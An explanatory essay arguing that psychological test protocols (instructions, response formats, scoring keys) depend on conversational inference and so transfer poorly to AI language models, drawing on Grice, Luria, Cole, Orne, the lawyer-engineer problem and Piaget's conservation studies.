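# Why psychology's test protocols are unreliable when transferred to AI

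## What a test protocol contains and what changes when the subject is a machine

A psychological test samples someone's behaviour under fixed conditions and turns it into a score. Psychologists have built such tests for intelligence, memory, reasoning, personality and many other traits, nearly all of them for people. Researchers have recently begun giving the same tests to AI systems, mainly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems can understand and answer questions in ordinary language, which no earlier non-human subject could do.

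*Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) describes a seemingly simple procedure in which the tester gives a model a set of questions, records its replies and checks their accuracy. By then, researchers had published model results on personality, working memory, logical reasoning, planning and creativity. Ivanova, a cognitive scientist then at MIT, warned that interpreting such results is much harder than collecting them. A person and a model can answer identical questions without taking the same test, because the questions are only one part of what a tester has to set.

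### The parts of a protocol

A test protocol is everything the tester decides in advance: the materials, the instructions, the response format, the procedure and the scoring key. One invented item can show what each part does.

> Hand is to glove as foot is to ...

The materials here are the words of the item, which do not show which relation between a hand and a glove matters. A glove covers a hand, keeps it warm and is often made of wool. The answer could be "shoe" if the point is outdoor covering, or "sock" if it is soft covering. The relation could even be spelling, since "glove" is one letter longer than "hand", and a very literal reader might answer "ankle" because it is one letter longer than "foot".

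Suppose the instructions read "Complete the analogy with the best word." A subject knows that the answer should be one word and, given some idea of what an analogy is, that the two pairs should share a relation. But the instructions don't specify what makes one word better than another.

The response format is how the subject answers. A blank line allows "shoe", "sock", "boot" and "slipper". A list of options such as "toe, shoe, leg, floor" removes most of the ambiguity. A list that includes both "shoe" and "sock" brings it back, but also suggests that the test's author thinks one of them is wrong.

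Procedure covers the order of the items, the time limit, any practice and feedback, and whether the tester will answer questions. These details can give hints that aren't in the instructions. A five-second limit suggests that the first word to come to mind will do, and a practice item about hats and scarves suggests that clothing is the theme.

The last part of a protocol is the scoring key, which lists the answers that count as correct. Subjects usually don't see it. If the key lists only "shoe", the scorer gives no credit for "sock", however good the reasoning behind it, and a crude scoring program may give none for "a shoe".

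### Constructs and validity

The tester uses the glove item to learn about reasoning by analogy, not knowledge of footwear. Reasoning by analogy is the test's construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure, and validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of a test score for a given use.

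On that definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores, not to the test itself, so each use of a test needs its own evidence. A mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor basis for judging their teachers.

The glossary also has a term for the problem with "sock", construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something extraneous to the construct. If half the subjects think of soft coverings and lose the point, the score sorts people by how they read the item rather than by how well they reason. Standardisation, which means testing everyone under the same conditions, does not fix this, because two subjects can understand the same wording differently.

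With people, test developers can catch the problem by trying items out on a pilot sample, asking subjects to think aloud while answering, and comparing scores with other measures of the same trait. Reading a language model's score as a sign of analogical reasoning is a new interpretation, and this evidence does not automatically support it because it is all about people.

### How listeners go beyond the words

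Most adults would probably answer "shoe" or "sock" without noticing that the item had left anything out. The best-known account of how they manage this comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort with some purpose that both sides accept. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute what "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that moment. Under it he placed four groups of conversational maxims:

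- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means saying nothing you believe to be false and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and put things in order.

In Grice's own example, a driver standing beside a stalled car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply literally gives only a location, but the driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker means beyond what the words literally say. Speakers can also withdraw an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the passer-by could add "but I don't know whether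 it is open" without contradiction.

On Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. The hearer also assumes that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. Grice left partly open why people follow the cooperative principle. He thought a dull but adequate answer was that they learn to in childhood and never lose the habit. He also hoped to show that the habit is reasonable for anyone who wants to exchange information.

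In *Gricean Charity*, Lee (2006) built on work by the psychologists Denis Hilton and Norbert Schwarz to argue that a test sheet is a conversation. The experimenter and subject share the goal of collecting answers. Subjects usually cannot ask what a question means, which encourages them to assume its meaning is obvious. They expect the experimenter to be clear and relevant. They also expect the experimenter to be truthful, since that person is often a professor or graduate student with authority over the subject matter. In return, they answer sincerely, address the question they think the experimenter meant, and don't write an essay when a multiple-choice answer is expected.

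A cooperative reader of the glove item will assume that the tester mentioned hands and gloves because the relation between them matters, and that the tester would have mentioned spelling if it counted. These assumptions rule out "ankle" but don't settle the choice between "shoe" and "sock" as easily, so conversational inference reduces the ambiguity without always removing it. How heavily subjects rely on such inferences is an empirical question, and psychologists have run many experiments on it.

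### Language models, prompts and harnesses

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text. Given the glove item, it may well produce "shoe", but it may also continue with another exercise, such as "Bird is to nest as bee is to ...", because worksheets often list such exercises one after another. The item works as a question only to the extent that an answer is the likely continuation.

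Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of requests paired with good replies. They then usually reward it for replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The resulting model treats the glove item as a request and answers it, often adding an unrequested explanation. The familiar chatbots are instruction-tuned models. Many recent ones also write out reasoning before answering, and the tester can often set how much.

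This extra training complicates the tester's work, because companies seldom publish what went into it. Ivanova gives the example of a 2023 preprint by Michal Kosinski, which described theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, as having emerged spontaneously in language models. But the model that did well had been trained on human feedback, with tasks that its developer, OpenAI, had not disclosed. Ivanova thought it reasonable to assume that these tasks included theory-of-mind puzzles, which are popular.

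A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Human testing has long used the same word for the question, stimulus or instructions that elicit a response, but a model's prompt usually contains much more than the test item. It may begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer or tester places before everything else, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Keep answers short." Chatbot users rarely see the system prompt, but the model processes it and the item as one continuous text.

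A harness is the software around the model that formats the items, keeps any memory between them, supplies tools and collects the answers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. An evaluation harness gives the model tasks, records what happens, grades the results and combines them. An agent harness lets a model act over many steps, for instance by editing files or browsing the web. According to the guide, evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together.

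### Matching the two kinds of protocol

AI testers now have a term close to the psychologist's "test protocol". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, including how the tester chooses items, formats prompts, queries the model and turns outputs into scores. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The parts of an evaluation protocol roughly correspond to those of a psychologist's test protocol.

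| Part of the protocol | With a human subject | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Printed or spoken items, pictures, objects | Items as text or images, which the harness inserts into a prompt |
| Instructions | Directions on paper or read aloud, often with practice items | System prompt, wording around the item, sometimes worked examples |
| Response format | Speaking, writing, ticking a box | Free text, a single letter, or a layout that a program can read; with some models, the probabilities of set answers |
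| Procedure | Order, time limit, feedback, rules about asking questions | Number of attempts, amount of reasoning, randomness of the output, tools, memory between items |
| Scoring key | Answer list or rubric, which a person or machine applies | Text matching, software tests, or a second language model with a rubric; a rule for combining attempts |

A row in this table can match in name but differ greatly in content. Ivanova describes a grammar test from 2022 in which subjects chose the right verb for sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds is/are ...". People received explicit instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every response. The models received the same sentences without this preparation or feedback, and they did badly. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave another model of that period, Chinchilla, a prompt with example sentences of similar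 structure, it did better than the human subjects had.

Psychologists try to test everyone under identical conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for identical scoring across models but allows the prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. Testers may therefore rewrite the instructions repeatedly to suit the model, a practice known as capability elicitation. The Network tells them to refine the prompt on one set of items and report scores from another, so that they do not fit the prompt to the test.

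The model's output also varies from run to run, so testers often give the same item several times, and the scoring key needs a rule for combining the attempts. If a model solves a task three times in four, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Which figure to use depends on whether the tester wants to know if the model can solve the task at all or if it can do so reliably.

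Hidden scoring rules cause problems for both the examiner and the subject. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks for AI agents, found a problem similar to the "sock" problem. A task could ask for a script without naming the file path, while the grading tests looked for it at one particular path, so an agent could write a good script and still fail. Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. It adds that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

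People who test humans have had longer to settle such matters. Three American professional bodies have jointly published standards for educational and psychological tests since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Consistent practices for evaluating AI are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which NIST, the US standards institute, sought comments until March 2026.

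### The argument in three steps

The case against carrying psychology's protocols straight over to AI runs like this:

1. The instructions of a test leave gaps. They do not state everything a subject must know in order to give the answer that will count.
2. People fill many of these gaps by conversational inference, on the assumption that the tester is a cooperative speaker.
3. In an AI system, training and engineers' choices about prompts, answer formats and harnesses fill the gaps.

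If this is right, a protocol that works with people depends on something outside its written text, which a tester who copies only that text will miss. Each step of this argument can be challenged. Test instructions may be complete enough for most purposes. People may give wrong answers because they reason badly, even when they understand the task as the tester meant it. And training on an enormous amount of human writing may have given a language model much the same conventions that people pick up in childhood, in which case it would fill the gaps in the instructions and often reach the same reading as a person.

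## How instructions tell human subjects what matters and which answers count

Whether a test's instructions are complete depends on how much they have to settle. Suppose a tester says that cotton grows only in hot, dry places and that England is cold and damp, then asks whether cotton can grow in England. Most people who have been to school will say no at once. They can do so because they already know five things that the problem leaves out:

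- Which features matter. Temperature and moisture count. Soil does not, although a cotton farmer might ask about it first.
- What knowledge to leave out. The answer must follow from the two statements, so a subject who has heard of English greenhouses should ignore them.
- Which answers the tester will accept. "No" is one. "Ask someone who has been there" is good advice but earns no credit.
- How much evidence is enough. Two sentences from a stranger have to do, with no chance to check them.
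- What the question is for. The tester is not curious about English farming and wants to see whether the subject can draw a conclusion.

A subject who knows the purpose of a question can often work out what matters and which answers count. Anyone who recognises a question about farming as a logic exercise will see that soil is irrelevant and that "no" is a sufficient answer. Someone who takes it as a real enquiry may get all of this wrong, in ways that would be reasonable in ordinary conversation.

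Written instructions can state what matters and which answers count, but practice items and feedback also define a task. If a tester says that all cows on an island are blue, asks the colour of a cow there and rejects the answer "brown", the subject learns to set aside what they know about cows. Because a single example fits many rules, they may also wrongly learn, for example, that silly answers are welcome. To catch such mistakes, testers use comprehension checks, such as asking subjects to repeat a problem or make up a similar one.

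### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

The cotton problem comes from Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who took a research team to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s. The state was collectivising farms and opening village schools, and Luria wanted to know whether such changes altered how people think. He describes five groups of subjects in *The Making of Mind*. Two were illiterate and had little contact with the changes: women in remote villages and peasants who farmed for themselves. The others were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers with a little schooling, and women who had studied for two or three years at a teachers' school.

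Luria expected odd questions from strangers to confuse people or make them suspicious, so his team began with long conversations in tea houses and around campfires. They only gradually introduced the prepared tasks, which resembled riddles the villagers knew. Subjects had to repeat each logic problem in full before answering, so that a misremembered premise would not cause a wrong answer.

A 37-year-old villager first said he did not know whether cotton could grow in England, because he had never been beyond Kashgar country. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it would not grow if the place was cold, but would if the soil was loose and good. The interviewer then told him that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there are. The villager replied, "We always speak only of what we see." He held to this through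 several repetitions. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered, "From your words it means that bears there are white."

The villager would not adopt the rule of answering "from your words." Others in the least schooled groups did so for cotton, reluctantly and after long discussion, but almost entirely refused to draw conclusions about the bears. The educated subjects gave the expected answers immediately, whether or not the premises were true.

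Sorting tasks produced a similar split. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and insisted that all four belonged together, because tools are no use without wood. When the interviewer said that another man had picked out the three tools, Rakmat said the man probably had plenty of firewood. Subjects with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category. Luria deliberately chose tasks with more than one solution, but still treated sorting by category as more developed thinking.

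### Syllogisms in Liberia

Luria's account consists of dialogues and gives no counts. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, reported numbers from a series of studies among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. They first asked a group of village elders to judge complete arguments, which the elders did with little trouble. The elders accepted the argument that the chief eats rice because everyone in the town does, and rejected the argument that an animal seen in the bush must be a black deer because some animals there are.

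Individual adults did worse when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. One man was told that Spider and Black Deer always eat together and that Spider is eating, and was asked whether Black Deer is eating. "But I was not there," he objected. "How can I answer such a question?" Told that he could answer anyway, he eventually said yes, and explained that black deer wander about eating leaves all day. His answer would be scored as correct, although he had not used the premise.

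The researchers then compared 30 non-literate adults with 30 high-school students. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Type of problem | Non-literate adults | High-school students |
|---|---|---|
| "And" (the two are together) | 27% | 73% |
| "Or" (one or the other) | 37% | 100% |
| "If ... then" | 40% | 97% |

These groups differed in age and way of life as well as schooling. A later study with yes-or-no questions included children of roughly the same age, nine to a group. Those who had never been to school got 64% right, second and third graders 82%, and fourth to sixth graders 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The samples are small, but age does not seem to explain the gap.

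Schooled subjects could also be misled. In another study, the students got every "and" problem right but only 17% of the "or" problems, while the non-literate adults got 61% of the "and" problems and 50% of the "or" problems right. By an oversight, each "or" problem had followed an "and" problem. The "or" problems had an affirmative first statement and a negative second one, as in "Flumo or Yakpalo is drinking cane juice. Flumo is not drinking cane juice." Most students gave a negative answer about Yakpalo. Cole and colleagues thought that the contrast with the previous problem had misled them. If so, the students, unlike the non-literate adults, were treating the order of the items as information about the answer.

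A pilot study tested whether people would let a stated rule override what they knew. One riddle began with the rule that a rice farmer may keep anything he sees in the bush. A farmer then spots a leopard, a trapper catches it and a hunter shoots it. Non-literate adults tended to award the leopard to the hunter, while eighth graders gave it to the farmer and cited what the experimenter had said. Across three such riddles, 10% of the adults' answers were correct, compared with 50% for third graders and 100% for eighth graders.

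### A difference in reasoning or in accepting the task

Luria concluded that his non-literate subjects had not learned to reason with syllogisms. They judged practical matters well and drew logical conclusions about them. But with unfamiliar material, they distrusted premises from outside their own experience and did not take them as universally true, so they treated the problem as a set of unconnected statements. Some of the strongest evidence comes from asking subjects to repeat the problem, which revealed an error that a mere refusal to cooperate would not explain. Told that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one person repeated the problem as a claim that precious metals do rust, followed by a question about gold.

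The other reading is that people reasoned competently but on a different task. The villager gave a coherent argument for refusing to answer: only those who have seen a place can speak about it, and he had not seen Novaya Zemlya.

Sylvia Scribner, an American psychologist who worked with Cole, tried to remove the misunderstanding. In *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research* (1976), she reports that she and expert translators wrote instructions for Kpelle villagers explaining that the problems were hypothetical. The experimenters also worked through practice problems with each subject, showing how the answer follows from the premises alone. Afterwards they asked for a new problem of the same kind. In one tailor's problem, you are cooking while your son is up a palm tree cutting nuts, you hear a sound, and you have to find out whether a nut fell or your son did.

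The tailor understood that the game involved reasoning, but his problem has several good answers, like a traditional kind of Kpelle riddle in which the most persuasive argument wins. If villagers took the syllogisms for such riddles, they may have cared less about saying yes or no than about finding a clever reason. If so, the instructions were complete but still didn't make clear what kind of problem this was.

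Scribner also recounts an episode from Joseph Glick, one of Cole's co-authors. Glick asked Kpelle farmers to put together the objects that belonged together, and most grouped them by use or appearance instead of by category. Many said this was the clever way to do it. Glick then asked how a stupid person might sort them, and got perfect categories. The story is an anecdote, apparently about a single subject, but that person evidently could sort by category and had thought it the wrong answer. Luria's subjects had likewise called people who sorted by category "stupid".

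Materials could have just as large an effect. Cole and colleagues borrowed an electrical box from an American laboratory. Subjects learned that one button gave a marble, another gave a ball bearing, and one of the two objects released a prize. Only 15% to 30% of each group went straight to the right button and then the prize, and many subjects seemed afraid of the machine. When the task used two matchboxes, two keys and a locked box of sweets, the figure was 70% to 80%, and non-literate adults did as well as schoolchildren. Different people took the two versions, but in a follow-up with seven variants, familiar objects in the first step helped both Kpelle and American children.

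When people do better on an easier version of a test, that does not prove they had only misunderstood the original. In memory experiments that Scribner describes, Kpelle villagers recalled few words from a mixed list until the experimenter asked for all the foods, then all the clothes, and so on. That instruction may have clarified the task, but it also gave people a plan for searching their memory, and coming up with a plan was part of the test. Familiar objects did not always help either. The "and", "or" and "if" problems were no easier when the experimenter put a cola nut and a palm kernel under a cup.

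The dispute is partly about what the construct includes. Luria counted the willingness to reason from a stranger's premise as part of theoretical thinking, and by that definition many of his subjects lacked something important. If the construct is only the ability to see what follows from a premise, their refusals are weak evidence about it. Schooling probably changes both the willingness and the ability, because pupils practise reasoning and spend years answering questions whose answers the teacher already knows. Comparing people with different amounts of schooling therefore cannot separate the two.

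### What subjects think an experiment is for

American volunteers, by contrast, went along with almost anything. Martin Orne, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, wanted to test whether hypnosis gives an experimenter unusual control over people, so he needed a task that people would refuse when they were not hypnotized. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how he failed to find one. Each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add each adjacent pair of numbers, which took 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter took the subject's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually," and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the subject did.

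Orne's team then made the work openly pointless. After each sheet, subjects picked up a card for further instructions, and every card told them to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still worked for several hours. When the experimenters asked why, subjects gave the task a purpose of their own, saying they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne calls this work highly informal, and each group had three or four people, so it illustrates how compliant subjects can be but doesn't show how common such compliance is.

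Orne argued from such observations that subjects treat an experiment partly as a problem to solve. They want the study to succeed, try to work out what it is about, and act accordingly, often without being aware of it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics", which include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, a subject who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne suspected that cues influence subjects most when they convey the study's purpose without being obvious, because people who notice what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

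A better-controlled experiment concerned sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. Orne suspected that frightening preliminaries caused some of the effects other researchers had reported. The subjects spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, and none of them experienced any sensory deprivation. One group first signed release forms and had a red panic button. The ten people in the other group had no button, and the experimenters told them they were controls. Of 14 measures taken before and after, 13 differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, and a combined test gave p = 0.001.

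Orne thought no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, because people look for a purpose even where there is none. Researchers can estimate the influence of these cues by describing the whole procedure to people who will not take part and asking how they would behave. If their predictions match the real results, the cues alone might explain those results.

### How examiners and children produce an answer together

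Subjects can also pick up the rules during a test, and the examiner may teach them without meaning to. The sociologist Hugh Mehan followed children from a teacher's first referral, through a psychologist's tests, to the committee meeting that decided on special education. He argued in an interview, *From Aha Moments to Ethnomethodology* (Tadic and Yu, 2015), that such face-to-face encounters can "constitute or construct" a special-education student. Marlaire and Maynard (1990) likewise concluded in *Standardized testing as an interactional phenomenon* that test scores are "collaborative productions" of examiner and child.

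Two videotaped sessions in Maynard and Marlaire (1992), *Good Reasons for Bad Testing Performance*, show how this happens. In one part of a standard test battery, a clinician says a word in pieces and the child has to put it together. After a rehearsal with "finger", one girl answered "window", "mother" and "table" correctly, but for "candy" she repeated the two pieces separately. When the clinician asked, "Can you say it fast?", she did and got credit.

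The next word was "road", which the clinician pronounced roughly as "roh-duh". The girl quickly said "rohduh". The clinician repeated the word more softly and asked her again to say it fast. She gave the same answer, and the clinician marked it wrong. Maynard and Marlaire point out that the girl had just learned that speed was what mattered, and that every earlier word had two syllables while "road" has one. In the other session, a second girl heard the same sequence of words and got "road" right, but nobody had told her to speed up. Two sessions are not enough to establish what caused the first girl's mistake, but the score sheet would record only an inability to blend sounds.

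The test manual warned examiners not to let their comments reveal which answers were correct. But the clinician said "good" after right answers and "okay" after wrong ones, and smiled or nodded only after the right ones. Maynard and Marlaire argue that instructions are always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every way a child will need a cue, so they do not call this incompetence. The request for speed kept the first girl from losing a point on "candy" for copying the clinician's rhythm, but it may have made her lose one on "road".

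Orasnu (1977), in *Constraints of Text and Setting on Measurement of Mental Ability*, concluded that there is no pure measure of intelligence, only measures of how people perform with a particular test-giver and set of problems. A score measures both the subject's ability and their acceptance of the tester's definition of the task. If Luria had scored the bear problem, the young Uzbek would have earned a point and the older villager none. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the villager couldn't draw the conclusion or was unwilling to vouch for bears he had never seen.

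## How human subjects fill gaps in a task by conversational norms

Psychologists can separate how people reason from how they interpret a task by keeping the problem the same and changing only what subjects can assume about the person who set it. If subjects treat an experimenter as a cooperative speaker, their answers should shift when the information seems to come from a machine, or when a change in the materials looks accidental. Psychologists have tested the first case with adults judging probabilities and the second with young children.

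### From an experimenter's words to an implied meaning

The adult studies use a problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Subjects read that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that there was a short written description of each person. They saw a few descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the chance that each one described an engineer. One was about Jack, a married 45-year-old with four children. He is conservative, careful and ambitious, takes no interest in politics, and spends most of his free time on home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

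The instructions do not say what to do with Jack's hobbies. The linguist Stephen Levinson broke down the way a hearer gets from a speaker's words to an implicature into six steps, which Lee quotes. Applied to Jack, they go like this:

1. The experimenter has told me about Jack's character and hobbies.
2. I have no reason to think that the experimenter is being uncooperative.
3. A cooperative experimenter would give me these details only if they helped to answer the question.
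4. The experimenter must know that we can both see this.
5. The experimenter has done nothing to stop me from thinking that the details help.
6. So the experimenter wants me to use them, and has implied as much by including them.

If any of these premises is false, the implicature disappears, so an experimenter can test the account by removing the cooperative speaker in step 2.

Step 3 is the hardest to determine. Lee considers the objection that an imaginative enough researcher can always find an implied meaning that makes a subject's answer look sensible, so nobody would ever count as irrational. She replies that researchers must collect evidence of how subjects understood the task, and that this evidence will sometimes show that they reasoned badly.

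A listener in ordinary conversation can ask why a task matters, but a subject in a standardised test usually cannot. Schwarz argues in *Communication in standardized research situations* that subjects still use their conversational strategies to work out how to respond, so they assume, often wrongly, that whatever the experimenter presents is relevant. An experimenter who sticks to a script cannot correct what the script accidentally implies. Lee thinks experimenters have a greater duty to be clear than ordinary speakers do, because they alone decide how the exchange will go.

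Hilton, in *The Social Context of Reasoning*, adds that hearers interpret a message partly by what they think of the speaker, so the same words should lead to different judgements when they come from different sources. He warns that researchers who overlook this can mistake rational responses for errors and blame them on the subject's cognitive shortcomings.

### Engineers, lawyers and a computer

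Kahneman and Tversky gave subjects a description of Jack, a member of a group of engineers and lawyers. Subjects thought he was probably an engineer whether the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or the reverse. Ignoring the proportion of engineers, called the base rate, is a mistake in probability. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are the odds in the group multiplied by how much more common such a description is among engineers than among lawyers. If it is four times as common, the chance that he is an engineer is about 63% in the first group and 90% in the second. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how well a description fits their picture of an engineer.

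Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, re-examined the instructions. Psychologists had compiled the descriptions from interviews and personality tests, which most people expect psychologists to be good at. A panel of experts, presumably also psychologists, had done the same task very accurately, and subjects would earn a bonus for coming close to the panel's estimates. Each subject also judged five people while the base rate stayed the same. If only the base rate had mattered, all five answers would have been identical and the task would have required little expertise.

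In the first experiment, published in 1991, 44 students visiting the psychology department at Heidelberg received a German version of the lawyer-engineer problem. They all read the same paragraph about a man, Hans K., and knew that he belonged to a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Half believed that a person had written the paragraph. The rest believed that a computer had picked the sentences at random from the files on Hans, and they received them as a numbered printout. The framing also varied. In the psychology version, students were told that psychologists had written the material and were good at the task. In the statistics version, they were told that unspecified "researchers" had written it and that statisticians were good at the task.

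The average estimates that Hans was an engineer were:

| Framing | A person wrote the description | A computer picked the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology problem | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics problem | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, the average estimate fell from 76% to 40% when subjects were told that a computer had selected the sentences, although the sentences were identical. By Bayes' rule, an estimate of 76% implies that the description is about seven times as common among engineers as among lawyers, while 40% implies that it is only about one and a half times as common. Subjects apparently gave the details much less weight when they thought nobody had chosen them for a reason.

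In the statistics version, the difference was in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Schwarz and colleagues suggested that subjects who were thinking about statistics saw a random selection as a fair sample of the facts about Hans. They acknowledged that they could not clearly predict this case from their theory, so the result does little to support it. The psychology result is much stronger statistically (p < 0.005), but each cell of the table had only 11 people. The researchers also acknowledged that the printout's layout, which differed from that of the typed paragraph, might have contributed.

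Their second experiment tested whether subjects treat whatever varies as the point of the task. In it, 48 psychology undergraduates at the University of Illinois judged Jack against a base rate of 30%. The average estimate for Jack was 73% among subjects who had first judged another man from Jack's group, 62% among those who judged only Jack, and 51% among those who had first judged Jack against a base rate of 10%. The experimenters never said which information mattered, and the subjects seem to have inferred it from what changed. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found a similar effect in 1979 and attributed it to an implicit demand to change the answer when the information changes, which is close to Orne's demand characteristics.

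Schwarz and colleagues concluded that research on biases may have made human judgement look worse than it is. In daily life, someone who describes a man's hobbies while you are guessing his job usually does so because the hobbies are relevant, so relying on such details, which causes errors in the laboratory, may cause few outside it. But they accepted that conversational cues did not explain everything, since subjects still underused the base rate even when it was what varied.

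Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) asked in *Presentation and Content* whether subjects' use of base rates depends on how they represent the problem. The base rate is relevant to Jack only if someone really drew his description at random from the whole group. A subject who overlooks or disbelieves the random draw has little reason to use the base rate, whatever they think of the speaker.

Researchers also disagree about what a "computer" or "random" label does. Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information* reviewed conversational explanations for several biases, and in 2011 he discussed them online with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Mercier doubted that such a label changes how people understand the sentences. He thought people use weak information because they find it hard to justify ignoring it, and the label gives them a reason to ignore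 it. On this view, the error comes from how people reason, not from how they interpret the task.

Igou replied that the inferences are probably mostly automatic. In an experiment he ran with Herbert Bless, people read one argument for a position and one against it. The later argument carried more weight only when both came from the same communicator, and Igou thought it unlikely that readers had stopped to consider why there were one or two communicators. Neither view has decisive evidence, so the six steps are best read as explaining why an inference is reasonable, not necessarily as describing what goes through a subject's mind.

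### Piaget's counters and the naughty teddy

Young children provide a separate test, because they can take as much meaning from an adult's actions as from the adult's words. The psychologist Jean Piaget studied conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In his number task, an experimenter lays out two matching rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and repeats the question. Children under about seven often say the longer row has more. Piaget thought they had not yet developed the mental operations needed to see that spreading out the counters does not change their number.

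James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested in 1975 that the experimenter's behaviour might mislead children. An adult who deliberately lengthens a row and then asks about it seems interested in length, even if the question is about number. Children who expect the adult's actions to be relevant to the question may answer about length instead.

To test this, McGarrigle and Donaldson made the change look like an accident. The experimenter first introduced a teddy bear who lived in a box and was "very naughty", liable to escape and spoil the game. In the intentional version, the experimenter said "Now watch" and lengthened a row of counters. In the accidental version, the experimenter acted surprised, took the bear out of the box and used it to disarrange the row. The experimenter then asked the same question in both versions. All 80 children did both, half of them starting with the intentional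 version. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* reviews this study and its successors in detail.

For two equal rows, 54 of the 80 children (67.5%) answered correctly after the teddy's accidental change and 33 (41%) after the deliberate one. Across four tasks, which covered equal and unequal numbers and lengths, the averages were 72% and 34%. Order also mattered. On the equal rows, 80% of the children who did the accidental version first got it right, compared with 55% of those who did it second. Counting only the version each child did first, 80% were correct on the accidental version and 35% on the deliberate one.

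Several teams repeated the study, and most found a difference in the same direction, though often a smaller one. In 1979, Paul Light and two colleagues tested 60 children on the length tasks. About 17% succeeded only after the accident, 17% succeeded on both versions, and 66% failed both. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye found no significant difference when the rows had seven counters instead of four. In a recent demonstration for JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, 20 children aged four to six answered correctly 12% of the time after deliberate changes and 62% after accidental ones. So children do better when the bear makes the change, but many of this age still fail.

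Another objection is that the teddy bear distracts children, who may not notice what happens to the counters and may repeat their first answer. The original tasks cannot rule this out, because none of the changes altered the true answer, so a child who ignored them could still answer correctly. McGarrigle and Donaldson also did not ask children to explain their answers, for fear that more talk with the experimenter would influence them.

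Light's team worried that children knew who was moving the bear, so they designed a version without it. Two children preparing to race each other at placing pasta shells on a grid first agreed that their containers held equal amounts. The experimenter then "noticed" that one container had a dangerously sharp chip in its rim, and poured its shells into a larger one. The experimenter now had an obvious reason to ask whether the amounts were still equal, since unequal amounts would make the race unfair. About 70% of the children said the amounts were still equal, compared with 5% in the standard task.

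Magali Bovet and two colleagues used the same procedure in 1981. In their study, 56% of the children succeeded only in the game, 25% in both tasks and 19% in neither. No child succeeded only in the standard task, as one would expect if the standard version has an extra obstacle.

The same conversational account gives reason to doubt these high scores. An adult who pours the shells out for safety and carries on with the game implies that nothing important has changed. Children could infer this and say "the same" without understanding conservation, just as others may say "more" because an adult has deliberately stretched a row. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* notes that children who succeed on modified tasks often explain their answers differently from those who pass the standard one, or rely on spatial cues that don't carry over to similar problems. It also cites the psychologist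 Larsen's complaint that the argument for hidden ability can never be refuted, because one can always claim that something else kept the child from showing it.

### Asking the question only once

A simpler change is to leave out the first question. Adults often repeat a question when they don't like the answer. A parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?" again after hearing "yes" is telling the child that the answer was wrong. A child who has just said that two rows are equal may take the repeated question the same way.

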